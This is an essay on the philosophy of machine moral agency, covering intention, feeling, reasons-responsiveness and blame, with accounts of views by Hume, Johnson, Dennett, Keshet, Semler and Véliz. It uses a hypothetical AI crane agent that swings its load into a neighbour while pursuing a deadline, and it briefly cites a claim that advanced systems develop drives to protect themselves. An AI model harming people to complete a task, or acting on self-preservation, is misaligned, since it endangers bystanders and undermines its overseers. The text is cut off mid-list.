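# Whether Machines Can Be Moral Agents: The Comparison Between a Human Killer and a Storm

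## The comparison between a killer and a storm

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that, on the usual view, can be morally responsible for what it does. Healthy adult humans are the standard example. Stones, trees and weather are not moral agents, and most people would say the same of very young children and animals. Since at least the 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists have disputed whether an artificial system could be a moral agent. The dispute has become more practical as companies let such systems carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

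Much of the argument depends on a comparison between two deaths. Suppose a man on a roof waits until his neighbour walks below, then pushes a loose chimney pot over the edge and kills the neighbour. Now suppose instead that the roof is empty and a gale blows the same pot down at the same moment. The neighbour dies of the same injury, and a doctor who examined the body could not tell which had happened. The family will blame the man, and a court will punish him. The family may curse the gale, but they will not think it did wrong or ought to be ashamed.

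The killer and the storm are equally responsible in the causal sense, since each brought about an outcome. Only the killer is morally responsible, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did. Both senses differ from responsibility as a duty, such as a rich country's responsibility to help a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two reasons not to infer moral from causal responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without yet having the powers that moral responsibility requires, and an adult who causes an explosion by flipping a switch, with no reason to expect it, may not be to blame.

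A thing can cause something bad without being a moral agent. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) writes that hurricanes and ceiling fans "merely behave", and gives the example of a patch of ice on which a pedestrian slips. The world would be better if the pedestrian had not fallen, but nobody can expect ice to keep to moral standards.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. The neighbour is a moral patient whether the man or the gale kills him, though only the man wrongs him. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, and a screwdriver is neither. Semler finds no obvious reason why every moral agent must also be a moral patient, though philosophers commonly assume it. A machine that could do wrong without being a moral patient would be strange but not contradictory.

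### Seven differences at once

The killer and the storm differ in at least seven ways, and someone might give any of them as the reason for blaming only the killer.

- Intention. The man meant the neighbour to die. The gale had no aim at all.
- Understanding. He knew what the pot would do, and he knew that killing is wrong.
- Feeling. He is sentient, which means that he can feel pleasure and pain. More broadly he has phenomenal consciousness: there is something it is like to be him.
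- Control. He could hold on to the pot or let it go, and nobody forced his hand.
- Reasons-responsiveness. He could recognise reasons for and against the act and act differently because of them. Had a child been walking beside the neighbour, he might have stopped.
- Community. He lives among people who blame one another, demand explanations and accept apologies, and he does these things himself.
- The effect of blame. Blame, or the fear of it, can change what he does next. No one has ever shamed a gale into dying down.

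The killer and the storm differ in seven ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. One or more of the seven features can be chosen in 127 ways, and each choice gives a rule of the form "blame whatever has all of these". Every one of those rules blames the killer and not the storm. Someone who thinks only feeling matters and someone who thinks feeling is irrelevant will therefore agree about both cases. They will disagree only about a being that understands but does not feel, or one that feels but does not understand.

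The usual textbook conditions do not settle the matter either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share at least three: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences, and the ability to consider them; and freedom to choose the act. The storm meets only the causal part of the first condition. The three conditions do not include feeling or membership of a community, probably because philosophers drew them up with quarrels between people in mind. Both sides in such a quarrel can assume that the accused feels things and belongs to the community, but nobody can assume this about a machine.

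### Cases in between

A better test takes the features away one or two at a time.

The man on the roof might instead have a seizure that jerks his arm, so that the pot falls and kills the neighbour. He still understands that killing is wrong, has feelings, and belongs to a community whose blame can move him. Yet nobody who knows about the seizure would blame him for the death, because he had no control over his arm and meant nothing by its movement. If he knew he was prone to seizures and climbed up anyway, he may be blamed, but for climbing. A person can therefore have every general capacity of a moral agent and still, on one occasion, cause a death in much the way that a gale does.

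A woman who carries an infection without symptoms visits her grandfather, who catches it and dies. She chose the visit and controlled every step of it, but she did not know she was infected, and if she had no means of finding out, she is not to blame. David Hume compares two killings that differ in the killer's knowledge in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Oedipus did not know that Laius was his father when he killed him, while Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he killed her. The infected woman also had no intention to kill, so her case does not show whether she is excused by her lack of knowledge or her lack of intention. A driver who races through a crowded street for fun, knowing the danger but sincerely hoping to hit nobody, is still to blame if someone dies. Blame for a death therefore does not require an intention to kill, though it may require that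 the person was doing something intentionally.

The seizure and the infection excuse a person who can normally be blamed, but the giraffe raises the question of whether that kind of being can be blamed at all. A giraffe that kicks its keeper to death can feel pain, controls its legs, probably wants the keeper gone, and can learn from reward and punishment. Still, people move it to another enclosure, or shoot it, without thinking it guilty. That is awkward for an older view on which responsibility depends only on the effects of blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where reward or punishment would be effective, and J. J. C. Smart defended a similar account in 1961. On a simple reading of these accounts, a trainable giraffe is responsible to some degree. Their defenders can accept that, or they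 can say that blame affects people in a way it cannot affect giraffes, through their understanding of what they did, which would make responsibility depend partly on understanding.

A four-year-old who pushes the pot off the roof is harder to classify. The child may mean to hit the neighbour, has feelings, belongs to a family that scolds and forgives, and changes when scolded, but few people would hold the child fully responsible. Semler thinks that a child can still do wrong, and considers the objection that adults call a child's act wrong only to teach the child. But adults also say this to each other about children they will never meet. If Semler is right, whether an act is wrong is a separate question from whether the doer is to blame, and a being could be capable of doing wrong without being the kind of thing that deserves blame. Others would say that the child is responsible, but less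 so than an adult.

Philosophers disagree more sharply about psychopaths. On one description, psychopaths know which acts count as wrong but cannot feel or appreciate why anyone should care. They plan, control what they do, and feel pleasure and pain. Semler concludes that, if this description is accurate, a psychopath who harms someone acts wrongly without being fully responsible, but warns that the studies are few and often conflict. Many people, and most courts, would blame the psychopath without hesitation. Because the verdict is disputed, the case cannot refute anyone's position, but it does show that "understanding" covers at least two things, knowing the rule and grasping the reason for it. Anyone proposing a theory of machine responsibility has to specify which one it requires.

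Suppose a food manufacturer sells contaminated milk. One department had seen a failed test and another had signed the shipping papers, but no single employee knew enough to stop the sale. People blame the company itself, not only its staff. The company has procedures for weighing reasons and can change its policy in response to criticism, but it has no feelings beyond those of its members. If it really is to blame, feeling is not necessary for blame. Semler allows that groups might qualify as responsible agents if they are genuine agents and have the right capacities. Someone who thinks feeling is essential can answer that the people inside the company do the feeling, or that talk of a guilty company is shorthand.

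So control is not enough for moral agency, and neither is the combination of feeling, aims and a capacity to learn from punishment, which an animal can have. The cases give the most support to requiring understanding and responsiveness to reasons. Whether feeling is also required is unresolved, and more cases from ordinary life would not help much, because every individual creature that clearly grasps moral reasons also feels. A company may respond to moral reasons without feeling, but that example is disputed. A machine that did so would be the first individual to have one capacity without the other. This is part of why machines are philosophically interesting, apart from the harm they may do. Semler suggests that AI systems may be among the marginal cases over which theories of moral agency disagree, and so could help people choose between the theories.

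### Plato's stones and Hume's sapling

The comparison between guilty people and guiltless things is much older than computers. Plato, in the *Laws* (in R. G. Bury's translation of 1926), proposes a murder trial for a mule or other animal that kills someone, unless it did so while taking part in a public contest. If the officials convict the animal, they must kill it and throw it out beyond the border. If a lifeless object falls on a man and kills him, the nearest neighbour must pass judgment on it, and the family then casts it out of the country. Plato exempts only lightning and other bolts from heaven. If a gale blew a chimney pot onto a man and killed him, the pot would be tried but the gale would not. The stated purpose is atonement for the victim's kin, and nothing in the passage implies that the object deserves its punishment, so a trial and a penalty can take place without blame in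 the modern sense.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume used the example of a tree to argue against a theory popular at the time, defended by Samuel Clarke among others, that people discover right and wrong by reason alone, as they discover truths of geometry. Hume argues by elimination. Reasoning can either compare ideas to find relations between them or infer matters of fact. If reason alone could find the vice in an act, the vice would therefore have to be either a relation or a matter of fact.

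Hume uses the example of an oak or elm to argue against the view that wickedness lies in relations. The tree drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually becomes taller than the parent tree and destroys it. The relations are the same as when a child murders a parent, since the older tree caused the younger to exist and the younger then caused the older to die. But nobody thinks the sapling is wicked, so the wickedness of parricide cannot lie in those relations.

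Hume anticipates the objection that the sapling, unlike the murderer, has no will. He replies that the will causes the murderer to act as the laws of matter cause the tree to grow, and that a different cause does not make the relation between killer and victim different. One could take the objection further than Hume does and say that the murderer's intention is about the victim, while nothing in the sapling is about the oak. Hume invites opponents to name a relation that lifeless objects cannot share. But they would also have to prove that merely perceiving this relation must move every rational being to act well, and Hume thinks no one can prove that without experience. The appeal to intention may therefore answer the sapling example without saving the theory.

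Hume next considers animals, which are not guilty when they do things that would be crimes among people. The usual explanation is that animals lack the reason needed to see that the act is wrong. Hume calls this circular. Reason can only perceive a wrong that already exists, so the explanation implies that the act is just as wrong when an animal does it, even though the animal fails to notice. His argument works against the view that understanding creates the wrong, but it is weaker against the view that understanding makes the doer blameworthy for a wrong that exists anyway. Semler's treatment of the child depends on that distinction.

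The remaining possibility is that vice is a matter of fact. Hume writes that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. You find the vice only when you look into yourself and notice "a sentiment of disapprobation". He compares vice to colour and heat, which the science of his day held to be perceptions in the mind, not qualities in objects. The *Enquiry* repeats the tree example in one sentence and replaces the unnamed parricide with Nero.

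For Hume, the killer's character matters, so people do not just happen to dislike murderers more than saplings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume holds that people are to blame for a bad act only when some lasting passion or trait of character caused it, which is why accidents do not count against them. Unlike the gale, the man on the roof has a character for observers to disapprove of. But Hume denies that reason alone could take anyone from the facts about that character to a moral verdict. For a machine, the account raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the machine has lasting traits of mind, and whether an impartial observer who knew of them would feel towards it what people feel towards Nero.

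### Tommy, and the artificial case

Semler asks the reader to suppose that Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Nobody can say whether Tommy did wrong or is responsible without knowing what Tommy is. Tommy might be a strong gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being, and the thesis is about what follows if Tommy is an AI system. In a companion example, Dottie knocks Shom over, and Dottie may be a tornado or a woman. Hume compares two cases, while Semler uses one sentence that stays true whatever Tommy is, so any change in the moral verdict must come from the kind of thing Tommy is.

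We judge at once that the human is a moral agent and the wind is not. Semler does not trust immediate judgments about the AI system, and explains why by imagining an alien, TJ, who lands on Earth, speaks English and deals with people normally, but whose inner workings nobody understands. Some people would immediately consider TJ a moral agent, and others would refuse to. People also have no steady intuition about whether it would matter if TJ's brain turned out to consist of gummy worms, or of tiny humans in a control room. Semler therefore wants a theory before making a judgment, and concludes that AI systems could be moral agents in principle but that existing ones are not.

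An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking steps of its own. Developers today usually build agents on a language model, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, often many billions. In the first stage of training, the program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. An algorithm then shifts the values slightly to make the fragment that really came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. Developers then train the model on conversations and tasks. People or other programs score its answers, and the algorithm shifts the values towards answers that score well. This is how developers instil habits such as following instructions or refusing to help with a crime. To make an agent, they connect the model to other software, which gives the model an instruction and a list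 of tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or the controls of a machine. The model produces text, often including some working-out, and then a command. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, from which the model produces its next command. This loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it. The adjustable values usually stay fixed during the task, and the model's next action changes because the text it receives has changed.

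*Artificial Persons* (2026) gives one of the more generous accounts of such systems. It says that at their best they reason well, plan thoroughly and reflect capably on moral questions, and that as agents they act autonomously on that reasoning. A third version of the death below the roof therefore involves an AI agent, which controls a crane and has instructions to clear the roof by noon. Its camera shows the neighbour on the pavement, but the crane still swings its load through the chimney.

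Unlike the gale, the crane moved towards a goal, and different instructions or a different camera image might have led to a different movement. The agent's working-out may even mention the neighbour, though it is unclear how much that proves. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle, where an observer who sees only the path it took cannot tell whether it recognised the alternatives, or recognised that there was a moral dilemma. The paper places all moral and legal responsibility with the people and organisations that develop and use the system. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reaches a similar result by arguing that people cannot assume a digital system is a moral agent, as they do of one another, because anyone with access can upgrade it or simply instruct it to change its characteristics. This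 argument has some force against present systems, but people can also change under drugs, threats or persuasion, and that possibility does not stop them from being moral agents.

Some authors combine several of the seven differences. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as intentional agency, choice between alternatives and causal control over the resulting actions. It argues that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. Other authors separate moral agency from responsibility altogether.

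| View | Difference it picks | Verdict on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have no intentions of their own | Intention: the man's aims are his, while a machine's aims come from the people who make, use or interpret it | Not moral agents; people answer for the harm |
| Blame requires the capacity to feel | Feeling | Not moral agents so long as they feel nothing |
| A machine with the right capacities would be responsible | Understanding and reasons-responsiveness | Possible in principle; Semler finds that existing systems fall short |
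| Machines are moral agents without being responsible | Control in a thin sense: interacting with the surroundings, acting without a prompt and adapting | Some can be sources of good and evil, but they are not to blame |
| Responsibility depends on practices of blame | Community and, in some versions, the effect of blame | Depends on whether people and machines can take part in blame together |
| No one deserves blame in the basic sense | None of the seven: the man is not the ultimate source of his acts either | Neither the machine nor the man deserves blame |

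## The view that machines have no intentions of their own

Many people would say that we blame the man on the roof and not the gale solely because he intended his neighbour to die, whereas a gale has no intentions. The reckless driver shows, though, that the purpose need not be to kill. Some philosophers hold that a machine never does anything on purpose, and so can be neither murderous nor reckless.

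The crane agent looks like a counterexample, since it swung its load in order to clear the roof by noon. Defenders of the view reply that this purpose belonged to the people who built the agent and gave it the job, much as a mousetrap's purpose belongs to whoever sets it.

### Johnson's landmine

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), starts from what she calls the traditional account of action. On this account, behaviour is an action, and open to moral assessment, if it meets five conditions:

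1. The agent has an internal mental state that includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers easily meet the last four conditions. When a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, a change inside the computer causes an outward event, and the event harms someone. But she argues that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and that even if someone described their internal states as mental, none of those states would be an intention to act.

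Johnson holds that an intending is more than a belief and a desire. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun within reach. John picks it up and fires, and Jack does not. Only John forms an intending to act, and Johnson attributes the difference to human freedom. She admits this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

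Johnson considers the objection that some computers are unpredictable too. Neural networks, for instance, learn from examples and can come to behave in ways their programmers do not understand. She answers that nobody can know whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. But then nobody can know that a computer lacks the right kind of freedom, so her answer does not support her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

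Even so, Johnson does not class computers with storms. Intentionality means being about or directed at something, as beliefs and wishes are, and she thinks that artefacts have a form of it because designers put it there. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The mine's designers and the soldiers who laid it were not there when it exploded, and they did not mean to kill that child. Unlike a rockfall, however, the explosion can be traced to people's intentions, which explain why the mine was in the field and why it went off under a footstep. Johnson calls artefacts "moral entities" for this reason. She wants moral assessment to cover the designer, the artefact and the user, because all three act together.

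Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns better methods as it goes. In time, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly what it does. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because the program learns the way people programmed it to learn. In her view, those who release it are responsible for risking other people's safety. She also fears that calling computers independent agents will lead people to think that technology develops by itself and to stop examining its designers' choices.

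The landmine suits her analysis well because its makers planned the one thing it does. Machines that find solutions their makers could not have found are harder to fit into it. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a 1990s essay (republished in 2020) on the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Daniel Dennett discusses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Dennett insists that Deep Blue, not its designers, won that game. None of the designers found the winning moves, and one would never have dared to consider the pawn capture that Deep Blue made in the middle of Kasparov's attack. Dennett thinks the designers deserve congratulations, but in the way Kasparov's teachers do when Kasparov wins. Johnson can agree that the machine contributed something of its own, because she claims only that it never acts alone.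 It is harder to attribute the aim of taking that pawn at that moment to the designers, since none of them had it.

### Keshet's argument from commitment

Joseph Keshet, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (June 2026), argues for a similar conclusion about transformer-based models, the family to which most current language models belong. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only an agent that bears commitments can be morally responsible.
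2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Therefore such systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

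Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a liar with someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure. The lie expresses a commitment, though a bad one, which the liar can defend or take back, while the movements of the seizure express nothing the person stands by. But a seizure removes control as well as commitment, so someone who thinks control is what matters would also excuse the person who had the seizure.

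The second premise relies on a distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks that there is a dog there, her intentionality is intrinsic. Her thought is about the dog and means something to her whether or not anyone interprets it, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet contrasts her with a thermometer that reads 22°C, whose intentionality is derived. The reading seems to be about the temperature only because people designed the device and know how to read it. If the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it would be odd to call it mistaken. Taking an action as one's own is a further ability. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands the future act as hers to perform, and can later recognise whether she kept it.

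Keshet defines free will as authorship, so a person who weighs reasons and acts on the best of them acts freely, even if the weighing had causes. His argument therefore does not need the mysterious freedom that Johnson relies on, and it would hold even if physics were proven to determine everything people do.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet points out that training a model to predict text rewards it for matching the way people write, whether or not the writing is true. He also draws on John Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), which argues that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, because a person could carry out the program's steps and still lack the understanding. In the best-known version of the argument, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering one string of Chinese characters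 with another. The answers make sense to Chinese readers outside, but the person inside understands none of them. A related worry is that a model trained only on text learns how words relate to other words but not to things, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Many models now process images and sound as well, but Keshet cites studies in which such models neglect the image and produce what the accompanying words suggest.

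Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is true only of the first stage. In the later stage, developers train the model on scores for answers it has sampled. If those scores depend on whether an answer is true or software works, training rewards more than resemblance to human writing.

### Why a random draw is not a choice

To produce each fragment of text, a language model first calculates a score for every fragment in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If fragment *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

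*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", is a number that the operator sets. The software then draws one fragment at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose the crane agent is about to issue a command, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "wait" a probability of 60%, "swing" 30% and "lower" 10%. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.6 the crane waits, between 0.6 and 0.9 it swings, and above 0.9 it lowers its load. The operator can change these odds without changing the model.

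| Method of drawing | Wait | Swing | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5, which favours the likelier options | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Top-k sampling with k = 2, which keeps only the two likeliest options | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest option | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Keshet argues that the varying results do not show that the agent could have done otherwise and chose what it did, because randomness makes an outcome uncertain without making the agent its author. If the neighbour dies because the random number came out as 0.7 and not 0.5, nothing about the agent explains the difference. Likewise, if the man on the roof pushed the pot only because of a random event in his brain, that event would not make him any more the author of what happened.

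This point is correct but gives Keshet's argument little support. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, and Keshet would still deny that the crane agent chooses. If anything in the agent resembles the weighing of reasons, it happens before the draw, in the calculation that gave waiting a probability of 60%. The sight of a child on the pavement might have raised that figure to 99%. Keshet therefore has to show that this calculation is not a weighing of reasons. He says that statistical correlations govern it, but a process that follows statistical correlations might also be a way of weighing reasons.

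### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argues that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail. He rejects the idea that there is a further, hidden fact about whether it really has beliefs. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, one works from its materials and the laws of physics. With the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. With the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

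This may seem to make everything a believer. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it will. Dennett answers that this adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do. He accepts that the method works a little for lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse path, which helped to explain how to protect a water pump. On his view, the killer differs from the storm in degree, because a few crude "wants" cover everything that lightning does, while predicting a person takes a vast number of beliefs and desires that work together.

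To show that these patterns are real, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone and asks her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner. An ordinary listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. If the Martians never think in terms of beliefs and desires, they miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

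Dennett also challenges the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. Nothing about a simple thermostat makes its states about heat, since an engineer could connect it to a water tank and it would regulate the water instead. But suppose the engineer adds a camera that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other settings in which the device would work, and Dennett thinks it eventually has beliefs about heat and about this very room. Keshet's thermometer and the woman who sees the dog would then be at opposite ends of a scale.

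In an appendix, Keshet replies to the intentional stance that it is a tool for prediction, and that treating a system as if it had beliefs does not make those beliefs mean anything to the system itself. Dennett would deny that there is any further fact about what beliefs mean to a system, so the reply restates the disagreement. It also leaves open how anyone could find out whether a state means something to the system that has it. If such meaning requires consciousness, Keshet's argument becomes a version of the view that blame requires the capacity to feel. Otherwise, the meaning must depend on how the system works, and research could in principle discover it in a machine. Keshet's reply to functionalism, the theory that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, has a similar weakness. He says that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough, but most functionalists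 also care about the causes in between.

Dennett himself argues in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that a system can be responsible only if it can have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He found little sign of this in Deep Blue, but there is some evidence of it in language models. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reviews studies in which models trained to have a particular tendency could describe it when asked. In another experiment, a researcher inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity to see whether its reports about itself changed. The model showed some awareness of its own states, though very unreliably. These results count against Keshet's claim that a model's computation involves no self-reference, but they do not show that a model is committed to what it does. Fenoglio thinks no such experiment could show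 this, because being committed means having a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you.

### Semler's test of existing systems

Semler also denies that existing AI systems are agents, but does not rely on intrinsic intentionality. Semler argues in the thesis that these systems lack mental states under either of two leading theories of what it is to have one.

Semler thinks the most plausible version of interpretivism, the family of theories that includes Dennett's, attributes mental states to a system only where doing so helps explain what the system does. Attributing them wherever possible would be too generous, since one can say that a volcano wants to erupt, and attributing them only where no other explanation exists would be too strict, since brain science might one day explain everything people do.

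Semler argues that beliefs and desires do not explain the behaviour of chatbots well. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and answers accordingly. A chatbot gives answers that fit together, but if the user asks it to produce its final answer again, it may name a different object each time, so it was never thinking of one in particular. Semler also cites experiments with simple ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. Language models did better when the correct answer was a common phrase than when it was an unusual one, which is expected of a program that predicts likely text but hard to explain by beliefs about ciphers. If chess acquired a new rule, AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, would go on breaking the rule however often it lost as a result, while a human player would soon learn.

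Representationalism holds that mental states are internal representations that have meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being without senses could still think about the world if it had language. Semler replies that this shows at most that some such being is possible, and that a program built to predict text may not be one. In one study, researchers varied the shape, history and use of an odd object, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, resembled people in deciding whether the object counted as a mop. But the study covered only mops, pencils and whistles. Even if representing the world would be the best way to predict text, it is risky to infer that a model must do so. Evolution, for example, often produces solutions that are not the best, which is why people breathe and swallow through the same passage and can choke.

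Semler's evidence comes from GPT-4 and other models of its time. Later models are much better at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, so some of the failures Semler lists are now weak evidence. The twenty-questions example remains stronger evidence because it depends on how chatbots work. A chatbot that has written nothing down has no fixed record of a choice.

### Whether the objection would rule out a brain

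A true description of a system's parts does not show that the whole lacks some ability. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, but it produces harmony, and a brain is a mass of cells that send signals to one another, but it thinks. Semler calls the mistake of assuming otherwise the "redescription fallacy", a term from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. People can make this mistake when they say, as they often do, that a language model is only a mechanism for predicting words.

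Searle holds that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, so he cannot object to mechanisms as such, and Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical. Both therefore have to say what brains do that transformers do not. Searle answers that the brain's causal features produce intentionality and that a program alone does not reproduce them, but this does not identify which features matter. Keshet mostly describes the model's workings as a series of small steps and says that these steps are not deliberation. One could describe the nerve cells of the man on the roof in the same way, and no single cell would be deliberating either.

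Johnson's argument is more vulnerable to the problem. Suppose scientists found that a slight difference between John's and Jack's brains explained why only John fired. If that would show that John did not act freely, the argument that excuses the computer also excuses John. If it would not, a complete causal explanation of a computer's behaviour does not show that the computer is unfree.

### Agents that plan over many steps

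Keshet extends his argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and may compare several attempts. He says these models choose among attempts by likelihood, consistency or an outside scoring rule, and never because they recognise one as the better reason.

The argument is weaker against an agent that works for hours. Suppose the crane agent writes a plan to remove the chimney first and then the tiles. Forty steps later it is still following the plan, because the model generates each command from text that includes the plan. If a cable blocks the load, the agent tries another route to the same goal. The plan guides the agent's next step and stays in place despite small obstacles, which is a large part of what an intention does for a person. A written record also answers the twenty-questions example, since an agent that wrote down its object at the start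 could keep to it. A language agent is also better placed than AlphaZero to cope with a new rule, because someone can tell it the rule.

The intentional stance is also more useful for such an agent than for a chatbot. Nobody could predict the crane's next hour by calculating the probability of each word, but a foreman who knows that the agent is trying to clear the roof, and that its camera has shown it the cable, can predict a good deal. Semler would still doubt that planning and tools are enough if word prediction produces all the behaviour. But by the interpretivist standard that Semler adopts, the foreman's better predictions are a reason to attribute aims and beliefs to the agent, provided that these stay stable when someone rewords the instructions.

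Keshet could reply that the plan has only derived intentionality, like a shopping list. A shopping list guides the shopper because the shopper understands it, and he denies that anything in the agent understands the plan. Semler adds that a genuine agent would have to keep learning after its developers finished training it. The crane agent can adjust its plan during the morning, but the model behind it stays the same. Unless someone saves its notes, it will begin the next job with no record of the neighbour's death.

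## The view that blame requires the capacity to feel

The man on the roof has been hurt, frightened and bereaved, so he knows something about what he is doing to his neighbour that no gale could know. Some philosophers think this is why we blame him. On their view, a machine that feels nothing is no more to blame than the gale, however well it plans. Keshet's argument left open what is missing when a state means nothing to the system that has it, and on this view the answer would be the capacity to feel.

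### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is identical to a person in body and behaviour but has no experiences. Philosophers use it to argue against physicalism, the theory that everything is physical. If such a creature could exist, they say, experience must be something more than the body. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie gives to charity, betrays its friends and stands up for the weak just as people do, but feels no sympathy or guilt.

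Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such a creature. That shows only that a thing can do good or harm without feeling anything, and hurricanes show as much already. She denies that a moral zombie could be a moral agent, and her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A moral agent is a being that others can fittingly praise or blame for what it does.
2. Such a being must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires understanding what its acts do to others.
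3. To understand what it means to inflict pain, a being must know from experience what pain is like.
4. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
5. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
6. Moral zombies and present algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

The third step is about knowledge, and the fourth and fifth are about motivation, so one part of the argument could fail without undermining the other.

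To support the claim about knowledge, Véliz imagines a zombie standing on a woman's foot. The woman asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain would move for the reason the woman gave. She does not require experience of the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, makes a similar point about a robot that looks after patients. The robot could follow every rule of good care with no idea why the rules are good. People know from experience how much neglect hurts, and they can draw on what they have felt to revise the rules they inherited.

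The claim about motivation comes from Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Véliz says that the "values" of an unfeeling AI would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, and that none of them would matter to the AI. She adds that acting without human help does not make up for this, since tornadoes also do that.

Véliz considers the objection that nobody can be sure machines feel nothing. She replies that nobody can be sure about rocks either, and that people who believe algorithms are sentient have to supply the evidence. She allows that caution may become appropriate if machines grow much more like us, which would probably require bodies like ours.

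A functionalist about morality would say that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz answers that algorithms pursue stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to hurt people might give it a rule against making anyone cry, but the robot would then not vaccinate children. Adding an exception for vaccines only produces a more complicated stand-in. This answer works best against programs with handwritten rules, which is not how developers build language models. Véliz gives more weight to a second answer, that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful, but it does not show that algorithms are blameless, because a true belief can have bad effects. Blaming an algorithm also need not excuse the people behind it, just as we can blame both a hired killer and the person who paid him.

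Two further objections appeal to what more advanced systems might be like. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued that such systems will develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, and one might think they could develop a moral drive too. Véliz replies that these are "drives" only figuratively, because the system feels no pull. Others might say that algorithms are not moral agents yet because they are not intelligent enough. In response, Véliz cites the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine might not care about people, but it does not show that such a machine would not be a moral agent, since it could be a wicked one.

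### Himma's argument from knowledge of right and wrong

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from conditions that do not mention feeling. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour, and Himma says that most philosophers require two capacities for this. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities:

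- understanding concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible";
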